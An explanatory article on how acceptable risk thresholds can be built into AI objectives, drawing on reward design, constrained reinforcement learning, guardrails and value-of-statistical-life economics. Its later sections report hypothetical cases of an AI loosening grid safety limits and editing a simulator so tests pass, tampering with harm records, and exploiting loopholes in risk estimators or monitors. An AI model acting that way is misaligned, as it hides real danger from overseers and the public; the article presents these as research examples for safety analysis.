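# Setting acceptable risk thresholds in AI objectives from evidence on what risks society tolerates

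## What it means for an AI objective to accept a risk

Setting an acceptable risk threshold for an AI system means deciding how much risk of serious harm to allow in exchange for the system's work. Aviation, nuclear and chemical safety regulators have faced the same decision for decades and publish limits on how likely a fatal accident may be. Economists and psychologists also study which risks people tolerate. With AI, the system itself may weigh risk against benefit, many times a day. It does so according to its objective, which is the quantity its developers build or train it to maximise, together with any limits on how it may do so.

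The harms at issue are catastrophes, meaning single events that kill many people or do comparable, largely irreversible damage. Human extinction is the extreme case. A risk threshold is the highest probability of a specified harm, over a specified unit (an action, a year, a deployment), at which the system may still go ahead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found no clear limit of this kind at the companies that build the most capable AI models. They also pointed out that a company accepts some level of risk every time it releases a model, whether or not it has set a limit. Likewise, an objective that weighs harm against benefit contains a threshold even if nobody wrote one down, which can be derived with simple algebra.

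### The break-even probability

Suppose a system can either act or do nothing. Acting brings a benefit B. With probability p it also causes a catastrophe, which costs L in the same units as B. Doing nothing scores zero. The usual way to score a gamble is by its expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as an average of how good each possible outcome is, weighted by probability. Here that gives

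(1 − p) × B + p × (B − L) = B − pL

which is above zero exactly when

p < B / L.

The ratio B/L is the break-even probability. The system proceeds when the probability of harm is below this ratio and holds back when it is above. The derivation holds even if the designer never thought about catastrophe. If the objective leaves the harm out, L is zero and the system proceeds however likely the harm is.

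If the catastrophe also wipes out the benefit, the break-even point becomes B/(B + L), which is nearly the same number when L is much larger than B. Setting the value of doing nothing to zero assumes that doing nothing is safe. If the same catastrophe could happen without the AI, p is the extra probability that the AI adds.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies this calculation to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. Reward functions are the formulas that score a system's behaviour while it learns by trial and error. For each one, the paper compares a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked, then solves for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. For example, an invented function that gives +1 for arriving, −10 for crashing and 0 for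 parking breaks even at a crash probability of 1 in 11, or ten good trips per crash. If trips are 10 km long, driving scores as well as parking even when the car crashes every 105 km.

Of the nine published functions that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash above the parked car, which makes even a *certain* crash acceptable. The strictest of the nine set an acceptable crash rate 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where the comparison is unfair.) These were research prototypes, so the result is weak evidence about the robotaxis now on city streets. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the function by hand until the car learned to drive to their satisfaction, without choosing a crash rate.

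*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined vehicle safety standards and found none that defines safety in a way a designer could turn into a reward function. Yet the choice of reward terms changes how the car behaves. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that agents trained on a reward with a full set of risk terms had a collision rate of 38.8% in dense simulated traffic, compared with 61.9% for agents trained on a pared-down version. Both rates are far too high for a real road, but the difference between them comes from the objective alone.

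Language models raise the same issue less visibly, because users rarely give them a formula. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) offered twelve models investments with different expected returns and risks, under instructions that didn't specify how to trade one off against the other. Every model was risk averse, to a degree that varied between developers. Fine-tuning (further training towards a chosen target) could set one open model's risk attitude quite precisely. These attitudes may not carry over to catastrophic risks, because choosing a portfolio is very different from risking a catastrophe and the models had to answer in a single token, with no room to reason. Still, a model given no risk limit has some default attitude to risk.

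### A power grid run by an AI

Suppose the formula applies to an AI that runs the power grid for 10 million people. The AI saves $1 billion a year, but it could cause a failure, such as a long midwinter blackout, that kills 1,000 people. To compare the savings with the deaths, the objective has to measure both in the same units, which means putting a price on deaths.

Economists do this with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death prevented. Imagine 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard. On average, one of them will die. If each would pay $1,000 to remove the hazard, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reaches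 the same total with 100,000 people who each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk. The EPA stresses that the VSL does not estimate what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The $10 million in these examples is the right order of magnitude. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

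Evidence for such figures comes in two forms. Revealed preference is risk tolerance inferred from what people, markets or governments do, such as who buys a smoke detector or how much extra a dangerous job has to pay. Expressed preference is risk tolerance inferred from what people say when a researcher asks them. Revealed preference can mislead because people may act without knowing the odds, as when someone buys a smoke detector with no idea how likely a fire is. Expressed preference can mislead because survey respondents don't have to pay for the choices they report.

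Knox and colleagues suggested building driving objectives along these lines, pricing every outcome in money and deaths at the VSL. For the grid, 1,000 deaths at $10 million each make L $10 billion. B is $1 billion, so the AI breaks even at a yearly failure probability of 1 in 10.

Most readers will find that limit far too high, since it means the region should expect a disaster with 1,000 deaths about once a decade. Using the Department of Transportation's figure only lowers the limit to 1 in 14. Existing safety limits are far lower. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulators in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion. By the same formula, an AI that priced deaths in money and accepted a yearly risk of at most 1 in a million would be valuing each life at $1 trillion.

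The 1 in 10 figure comes from the exchange for each of the 10 million residents, who saves $100 a year and takes on a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a grid failure. This is the same exchange as in the EPA's example, and it looks ordinary for any one resident. But the formula doesn't account for the deaths happening together. It gives the same score to 100 separate deaths every year and to 1,000 deaths at once every ten years, and much of the evidence on risk tolerance concerns whether people see those as the same.

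### Individual and societal risk

Safety regulators deal with this by using two measures. Individual risk is the yearly probability that a given person dies from a given source. Societal risk is the yearly probability that one event kills at least a given number of people. In its guidance on major chemical hazards, *COMAH Safety Reports*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes the concern behind the societal measure as "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

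The same societal risk can come with very different individual risks. At break-even, the grid's societal risk is 1 in 10 for an event with 1,000 deaths, while the average resident's individual risk is 1 in 100,000. If the same AI were in charge of an isolated town of 20,000 people, and its failure also caused 1,000 deaths, the societal risk would still be 1 in 10 but the individual risk would be 1 in 200. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, links individual risk to fairness in how harm is spread across the population, and societal risk to the total effect of large accidents. It adds that rules can be too strict as well as too lenient. A region that rejects the grid AI gives up $1 billion a year, which is equivalent to preventing 100 deaths at $10 million a life.

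### Refusing the trade

Expected utility theory does not let an AI objective treat any outcome as too bad to risk, though it is natural to think a well-built objective should. The reason is one of the theory's axioms, continuity. It states that for any three outcomes A, B and C, where A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as having B for sure. Stefánsson explains in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that, as a result, no outcome is so bad that one should refuse to risk it for a likely enough small gain. Suppose B is a wonderful society, A is the same society plus one extra minute of happy life for one person, and C is the extinction of humanity. The axiom still requires some probability of extinction, however tiny, at which the extra minute is worth the risk.

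Many people resist the idea of accepting a small chance of catastrophe for a small gain. A common reply is that everyone makes such trades: a person who drops a £5 note will cross back over the road for it, at some small risk of being killed by a car. Stefánsson objects that people's taking such risks doesn't show that refusing them would be irrational, and that they may not have considered the danger. His own argument is harder to reject. It ranks all outcomes from worst to best and makes two assumptions. The first is that the decision-maker will accept, in place of any outcome, some gamble between the outcomes just above and below it. The second is that whenever the bad result of a gamble gets one step worse, a higher chance of the good result can compensate. Applying the second assumption repeatedly leads to the conclusion that the decision-maker will risk the very worst outcome for the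 smallest improvement. Stefánsson finds that one can consistently avoid this conclusion by defining a set of catastrophic outcomes and denying that a higher chance of the good result can compensate for the bad result moving into that set, but someone then has to decide which outcomes belong in it.

Even an absolute ban has to account for probability. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what an absolute ban on some kind of act implies when nobody can be sure whether a given act is of that kind. A ban that applies at any probability above zero forbids almost everything, because almost any action has some chance of turning out to be the forbidden kind, while a ban that applies only at certainty forbids almost nothing. The remaining option is a ban that applies above some probability in between, which is a risk threshold. His example is criminal punishment. A society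 that may never knowingly punish an innocent person, and that demands absolute certainty of guilt, can't convict anyone, but one that accepts less certainty will, over enough trials, punish some innocent people. Similarly, an AI ordered to run a power grid with no risk of a fatal failure could not run it at all.

### A threshold needs a unit

Huemer also found a problem with the threshold in between. If two acts each carry a risk just below the limit, each is permissible alone, but doing both is forbidden because their combined risk is above the limit. He treats this as a paradox for moral theories that contain absolute bans. In practice, anyone who writes a risk limit into a machine also has to specify what the limit covers, such as a single act or a series of acts.

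In the grid example, a limit of 1 in 10 per year is about 1 in 83,000 per hour. If an engineer copied the 1 in 10 into a rule that the AI applies every hour, the rule would permit about 876 disasters a year. Risk also adds up over longer periods, so a system with a 1 in 10 yearly risk has about a 65% chance of failing at least once in a decade. It adds up across copies too, so a developer that installs the system on 100 grids, each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk, should expect a failure somewhere about every ten years.

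Established industries set risk limits per unit of activity or time. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Nuclear limits are set per reactor-year. A limit also specifies which accidents it covers. US rocket launches used to have a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), but the regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is roughly the same total. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of twelve months would suit the business year, but they note that a terrorist who gets help from a model might need several years to build a biological weapon, so the harm would fall outside that period.

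### Likelihood, acceptability and authority

Arguments about AI risk often conflate how likely a harm is, how likely it may be before the system has to stop, and who decides that limit. Published probabilities of disaster cover only the first. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%, while language models clustered around 10%. Two researchers who both estimate 5% can still disagree completely about whether to go ahead. Evidence about which risks societies tolerate is relevant to what limit to set and whose view should set it, but it can't improve forecasts of harm. Researchers who would all stop at 1 in a million could still disagree about whether current systems are anywhere near that level.

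Who should decide is a difficult question because the people who gain from a risk are often not the people exposed to it. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, written with the process industries in mind, makes this point and concludes that personal attitudes to risk have to give way to an aggregate public attitude, which Parliament defines in Britain. Sir Frank Layfield, who reported in 1986 on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, wanted the public to have a more direct role. He held that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and recommended that the safety regulator publish its tolerable levels so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE then published them. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set thresholds for frontier AI, and observe that for now companies set them implicitly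 each time they decide to develop or release a model. In the grid example, whoever sets the $10 million figure is likewise deciding for 10 million people.

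## How a risk limit is built into an objective

Suppose the region in the grid example limits the chance of a failure that kills 1,000 people to 1 in a million per year. Designers can build that limit into the AI's objective in several ways, and the AI's behavior will depend on which they choose, even though the number is the same. Some designs penalize risk, which lets the AI take more of it whenever the benefit is large enough, while others set a ceiling that applies however large the benefit is.

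### A price on expected harm

The simplest objective subtracts expected harm from expected benefit:

score = expected benefit − w × expected harm

The designer chooses the penalty weight, w. If the grid AI's objective measures harm in deaths, w is the penalty in dollars for each death. As calculated earlier, w must be $1 trillion for the grid's break-even point to be 1 in a million.

The break-even risk is 1 in a million only while the savings are $1 billion. If fuel prices rise and the AI can save $2 billion, it will accept a risk of up to 2 in a million under the same weight. An economist may accept this, since a larger benefit can justify a larger risk. But a regulator who has promised residents a fixed limit can't keep that promise with a weight alone.

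### A ceiling on expected cost

For a fixed limit, researchers often use a constrained decision process. A decision process is a mathematical model of a series of choices in which each action affects what happens next. The constrained version keeps a separate account of cost:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ c

The designer chooses c. If the cost is 1 in a year with a disaster and 0 in any other year, the expected cost is the yearly probability of disaster, and c is 1 in a million.

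In an early experiment, changing the risk limit changed the route a simulated agent took. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained the agent to reach a goal beyond two pits of lava. A narrow bridge ran straight between the pits, but random noise in the agent's movements could make it fall in. A longer route went safely round. A separate neural network, the safety critic, estimated the chance that each action would eventually lead to a fall, and the agent could choose only actions with an estimate below a set limit. The agent took the longer route when the limit was 0.05 and went straight between the pits when it was 0.2.

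Srinivasan and colleagues tuned their limits for good performance in a practice environment, much as the self-driving teams had tuned their rewards. They also proved a safety guarantee, but it assumes that the critic is accurate and that every action that can directly cause a failure does so with a probability above the limit. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the rare accidents that a catastrophe limit is meant to control.

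A standard technique turns a ceiling back into a price. It moves the constraint into the score and multiplies it by a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − c)

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, with the right λ, the highest possible value of this score equals the highest reward available under the ceiling. The proof requires that at least one policy (a rule for choosing actions) keeps the cost strictly below c. Each such ceiling therefore has a matching penalty weight, which depends on the options available to the system.

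The grid AI might have a cautious mode, which saves $900 million a year with a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster, and a fast mode, which saves $1 billion with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The fast mode saves $100 million more but adds about 0.01 expected deaths, so the two modes tie when each death is priced at about $10 billion. That is a hundredth of the $1 trillion in the earlier calculation, even though the ceiling is 1 in a million in both cases. The price that matches the ceiling would change again if the AI had different modes.

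Even the matching price doesn't reproduce what the ceiling allows. Under the ceiling, the AI may run in fast mode for about 33 days a year. At any price above $10 billion it never uses fast mode, at any lower price it always does, and at exactly $10 billion every mix scores the same. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a patrol task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much as possible of the rest in a corridor between them. No fixed set of reward weights makes it meet these targets. If one room gives more reward than the other, the agent never visits the room that gives less. If both rooms give the same reward but less than the corridor, it spends half its time in the corridor and too little in the rooms. If all three give the same reward, every way of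 dividing its time scores equally well.

Their remedy is to keep adjusting the weights during operation, raising a weight after a period in which the agent misses its target and lowering it after one in which the agent does better than required. They prove that the agent then meets its limits in the long run, with close to the best possible reward. But a grid that has never had a disaster does better than required every year, so the penalty for disasters would fall towards zero until the first one happened. To avoid that, the designer would have to adjust the penalty using estimates of risk instead of the accident record.

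### Limits on the worst cases

A cap on expected deaths still treats 1,000 deaths at once like 1,000 separate deaths. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, give learning methods for two ceilings that look at the worst outcomes instead. One is the chance constraint:

probability that cost ≥ a is at most b

The designer chooses a size of loss, a, and a limit, b, on the probability of losing that much or more. Societal risk limits take this form, so the region's rule fits directly, with a at 1,000 deaths and b at 1 in a million. Chow and colleagues consider this kind of limit well suited to cases with a clear failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. Its weakness is that it ignores how far a loss exceeds a, so a failure that kills 100,000 people counts the same as one that kills 1,000.

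Conditional value at risk (CVaR) addresses this by averaging over the worst cases:

average cost in the worst 1 − α of cases ≤ b

To set a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the designer chooses a confidence level, α, and a tolerated average loss, b. With α at 99.9%, CVaR is the average loss over the worst one year in a thousand. A grid with a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people has a CVaR of 1 death, because only a thousandth of those worst years contain the disaster. If the disaster would kill 100,000, the CVaR is 100 deaths. Setting b at 10 deaths would therefore allow the first grid but not the second.

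However, CVaR can appear to penalize catastrophe more than it does. When the probability of the disaster is smaller than the fraction of worst cases being averaged, CVaR is expected deaths multiplied by a constant, which is 1,000 in this example. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 10 deaths also has a CVaR of 1 death. To make the objective treat one large accident as worse than many small ones, a designer has to set α so high that the average covers little except the disaster itself.

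### Staying close to what people already do

All of these designs need someone to define harm and estimate its probability. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that needs neither, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, for example the things a human operator might do, weighted by how likely the operator is to do them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so

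expected cost ≤ expected cost of the base distribution / q

In the examples in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as sampling from the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. The bound applies to every kind of harm, including those nobody thought to list.

The number to choose, q, limits risk relative to existing practice. If the limit for the grid disaster is 1 in a million a year and human operators would cause it with a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, a q of 0.1 keeps the AI within the limit. If the human risk is already 1 in a million, q has to be 1, and the AI can only imitate the operators. This calculation treats a whole year of operation as a single choice, but Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. When an AI picks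 each step separately with a q of 0.1, a disaster that takes three unusual steps in a row can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under human control.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also relies on a human, but as a mentor who can take over. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of how the world might work. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to more than β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. If the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero reward, the agent leaves the decision to the mentor.

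The designer chooses β. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for an event that has never happened, the chance that the agent ever causes it first, without the mentor, is at most

(1 − β) / m

where m is the probability that the agent initially gives to one particular model. That model matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. While the model remains among those the agent considers, any plan that leads to the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent avoids it. The proof works even if nobody can describe the event, provided that the real world is among the agent's models and that a program of limited complexity could detect the event.

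This ceiling applies to the agent's whole lifetime. An agent with β at 0.95, which Cohen and Hutter call "95% pessimistic", is not necessarily 95% safe. If m is 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a bound of 50, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. With the same m, keeping the lifetime risk to 1 in a million would require a β within one billionth of 1. Nobody knows m, though Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the probability of the true model. Their agent also requires too much computation to be practical unless its models are very simple.

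### Blocking actions above a threshold

A guardrail leaves the AI's main objective alone and vetoes individual actions:

reject an action if its estimated probability of harm > C

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied how to make the estimate cautious. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data, where one expert is right but nobody knows which. Averaging the predictions could understate the risk, because the other experts could outweigh the one who is right. Using the highest probability of harm that any expert predicts can't understate the risk, but it may be far too strict. The paper's guardrail therefore considers only theories that are plausible enough given the data, and a second number, α, sets how plausible they must be.

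One experiment tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that exploded if a payout was too high. Each game lasted up to 25 pulls. The design imitates cases where the user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked very little and the agent often died. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities allowed many deaths when C, the maximum risk allowed per pull, was 0.1, because 25 pulls at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

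Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make such checks part of a larger plan. A world model predicts the effects of what the AI does, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the chance that it won't. They want the specification to include society's risk criteria, ideally settled by collective deliberation. Evidence on what risks people tolerate would enter the specification, for example as a curve that gives the permitted yearly frequency of accidents of each size. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares what such methods could achieve to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but says they can't yet give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

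### From a yearly limit to a single action

Because a guardrail checks one action at a time, a yearly limit needs converting. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and the AI takes a million actions a year, each with the same independent risk p. The yearly risk is

1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000

which is very close to 1,000,000 × p when p is this small. Each action may therefore carry a risk of at most 1 in 100 billion.

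Nobody could confirm a limit of 1 failure in 100 billion actions by watching the system run. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver, which suggests a failure rate below about one in a million miles as long as conditions stay the same. By the same logic, confirming the 1 in 100 billion limit with 95% confidence would take about 300 billion actions without a failure, or 300,000 years at a million actions a year.

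Dividing the limit equally is also crude, because most of what a grid AI does carries almost no risk, while a few actions, such as restarting the network after a storm, carry much more. An equal limit could forbid the restart even when plenty of the year's allowance remains, yet permit it if the AI split it into a hundred small steps. The methods of Chow and colleagues instead let the system take into account how much of the allowance it has already used when choosing an action, so it can use the rest where it helps most.

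The conversion works even if the actions are not independent, because the chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Independence affects how many failures happen together. In the earlier example of 100 grids that run the same AI, each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk, independent failures would mostly come one at a time, about every ten years, and kill 1,000 people each. But copies of one model share its flaws. If every failure comes from a single flaw that the same unusual input triggers everywhere, all 100 grids fail together about once in 1,000 years and 100,000 people die. Each grid's risk and the expected 100 deaths a year are the same in both cases, so a limit on each copy's risk does not distinguish between them.

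Shared flaws also weaken backups. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two redundant parts, each with a failure rate of 1 in n, fail together at a rate of 1 in n² only if their failures are independent. If two AI monitors each miss 1 dangerous command in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss about 1 in a million. If just 1% of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will miss about 1 in 90,000.

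### When the number stops limiting the risk

A threshold applies to the estimated probability of harm, and the estimate can be wrong. Suppose the limit C is 1 in 100 billion and a guardrail rates an action at exactly that level, but there is a 1 in a million chance that the guardrail has misunderstood the situation and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. Then the overall risk is at least 1 in a billion, which is 100 times the limit. For very strict limits, most of the risk comes from the chance that the estimator is wrong, and lowering C further does not reduce that chance.

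Formal proofs have a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan that is provably safe according to a world model that has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Over n steps, the proof supports a probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in a million and the plan takes a million steps, this lower bound is only 37%. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a system is safe, because errors elsewhere, such as in its memory or planning, can also lead to unsafe decisions.

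Errors in estimating risk are more dangerous when an AI searches hard for the best plan, because the search tends to find plans whose risk the estimator missed. Suppose there are 10,000 plans, and the 100 that save the most money are dangerous. An estimator that independently catches each dangerous plan 99% of the time lets one through on average. An AI that chose at random among the approved plans would pick a dangerous one about once in 10,000 tries, but an AI that always chooses the approved plan that saves the most money picks a dangerous one whenever any gets through, which happens 63% of the time.

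The slot machine experiment provides some evidence of the underlying problem. With large values of α, the guardrail often overestimated harm across actions as a whole, but the overestimates came from less dangerous actions. It usually underestimated harm for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

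The definition of harm can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm happens with one that predicts when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, but if the records go wrong, the theory about records fits better. An AI that relies on that theory could satisfy its limit by tampering with the records. A guardrail with a small enough α is likely to take both theories into account, so it could block the first attempt at tampering, provided that the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

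### How much a safe objective has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information an objective must contain to be safe when a very capable AI pursues it. In one example, a utility company uses an AI to maintain its grid software and rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens those limits. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout but lower the measured risk, so a risk limit based on outages and test results would not stop the AI.

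The designer could forbid this particular trick after noticing it. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance, and they prove a theorem about it under the following conditions:

- The objective scores only outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the AI learns about its environment.
- The AI knows the environment and finds the policy that scores highest.
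- Pursuing an arbitrary objective this well gives much worse results than acting at random. A robot with random controls falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world.
- The true value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other outcome, and of which outcomes the AI can bring about.

They call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold V, which lies between the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective and the value of acting at random. To stay above V, the objective must contain at least

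D / a

bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here a is the largest average probability with which a capable AI could bring about any one outcome. D measures how far V lies above v, a figure slightly higher than the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. (Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v.) Roughly, D is the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, and 1/a is the number of safe outcomes the objective has to cover, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

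Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the software agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The total depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and a is 1 in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. For D to reach a terabyte, v would have to be a fraction whose denominator has trillions of digits. It could be that small, because an outcome here is a complete record of everything the agent will observe and almost all possible records are gibberish, but nobody has measured v.

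The condition that outcomes have independent values is also strong, because it means that learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about whether the next one is. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes that share the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound can remain huge, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorems also concern objectives that add up scores for outcomes, so they directly cover a penalty weight but not a separate ceiling or guardrail, although those also need a description of harm. A limit of 1 in a million takes only about 20 bits to write down, so if Marklund and colleagues are right about the size of the bound, nearly all the information a safe objective needs is about what counts as harm.

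Their last theorem is more encouraging. It applies to an AI that is penalised for departing from harmless baseline behaviour and has a setting for how strongly it pursues its objective. If some baseline policies are better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, there is an objective and a strength of pursuit that together do better than the baseline. Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by keeping a model close to its original version during training or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective as people watch what the AI does. The theorem proves that a suitable strength exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it or to convert it into a yearly probability of disaster.

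## What people pay and are paid for small risks of death

An objective that subtracts expected deaths from benefits needs a penalty weight for each death. Governments have needed a similar number for decades to decide which crash barriers or pollution rules are worth their cost. Many take it from research on the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists estimate from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, from what people spend on safety, and from surveys.

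### Extra pay for dangerous jobs

Wage studies compare workers who are similar except for the danger of their jobs. Viscusi (2017), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, gives the standard equation:

hourly wage = β₀ + β₁ × fatality rate + β₂ × other characteristics + error

The fatality rate is the yearly chance of dying on the job. The other characteristics describe the worker, the job and the region. The coefficient β₁ is the extra hourly pay for each extra unit of risk when the other characteristics stay the same.

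Suppose a study measures risk in yearly deaths per 100,000 workers and finds that β₁ is $0.05 an hour. Full-time work is about 2,000 hours a year, so a job with one more yearly death per 100,000 workers pays $100 more a year. Together, 100,000 workers receive an extra $10 million for one additional expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

Most studies use the logarithm of the wage, so the coefficient measures a proportional change in pay. A coefficient of 0.002 means that one more death per 100,000 workers raises pay by 0.2%. At an average wage of $25 an hour, that is again 5 cents, which gives the same VSL.

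Five cents is a small effect to detect among the other reasons wages differ, so the estimates depend heavily on good data. Dangerous jobs also cause more nonfatal injuries, and a study that ignores them may attribute the extra pay for those injuries to the risk of death. Only about a third of the estimates that Viscusi collected account for nonfatal injuries. Many older studies also relied on incomplete fatality rates, such as those from voluntary reports by a sample of firms. Newer American studies use a government census that verifies each workplace death against several sources. The median US estimate is $11.1 million with the census and $4.0 million without it, perhaps partly because errors in measuring the risk hide some of its effect on pay.

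### Safety purchases and surveys

A single purchase gives only an upper or lower limit on someone's VSL. Suppose a safety feature costs $500 and cuts a driver's chance of dying by 1 in 20,000 over the life of the car. A driver who buys it has a VSL of at least $10 million, and one who declines has a VSL of at most $10 million, assuming both know the odds and the feature does nothing else. To get an estimate instead of a limit, economists can study how car prices vary with safety, or house prices with nearby hazards, much as they study wages.

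*The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002) reviews more than 60 studies, from ten countries, of how fatal risks affect pay and prices. Its median value of a statistical life from American labour, product and housing markets is about $7 million, which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission cites in a Federal Register notice (2026). Adjusting for inflation alone would raise that to roughly $13 million today.

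Surveys can cover risks that no job or product carries, because the researcher describes a risk and asks what people would pay to reduce it. But the UK Treasury warns in *The Green Book* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. It recommends using surveys only where robust evidence from actual behaviour is unavailable.

### How far apart the estimates are

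Viscusi's collection contains 1,025 estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from 68 wage studies. The average is $12.0 million in 2015 dollars, but 5% of the estimates are below −$1.7 million and 5% are above $35.7 million. A negative VSL would mean workers accept lower pay for more dangerous work. Because that is implausible, researchers and journals are reluctant to publish such results, and none of the 68 studies has a negative best estimate. Implausibly high results are easier to publish, which raises the published average.

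To correct for this publication bias, economists compare precise estimates with imprecise ones. If researchers published everything, the imprecise estimates would scatter evenly above and below the precise ones. If the low results are missing, the imprecise estimates will be higher on average. The simplest correction fits a line:

VSL estimate = α₀ + α₁ × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. The constant α₀ is the value the line predicts for a perfectly precise estimate, so it serves as the corrected VSL.

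Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, found that correcting for publication bias cuts the average wage-based VSL by 70–80%. Viscusi got very different answers depending on which estimates he included and what else the equation took into account:

| VSL in millions of 2015 dollars | All 1,025 estimates | Best estimate from each study |
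|---|---|---|
| Published average | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Simple correction | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Viscusi's preferred correction | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Preferred correction, US studies with census data | 11.4 | 4.4 |

The simple correction probably goes much too far, because it treats any link between higher estimates and larger standard errors as bias. A group of well-paid workers can have both a higher VSL and a larger standard error without any bias. Viscusi's preferred correction allows for differences in income, data and method. He uses the full set of estimates because he thinks researchers introduce further bias by choosing one best figure, perhaps favouring a number close to earlier studies. This is reasonable, but the full set also includes results that the researchers trusted less.

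The problem is worse for surveys. Masterman and Viscusi attribute about 90% of the average published survey VSL to publication bias.

### The values governments use

US departments use values near the top of the corrected range. The US Department of Transportation adjusts its value each year for prices and real incomes, which has raised it from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million. An AI with a penalty weight fixed at the 2012 value would now accept 56% more risk for the same dollar benefit than one with the current value.

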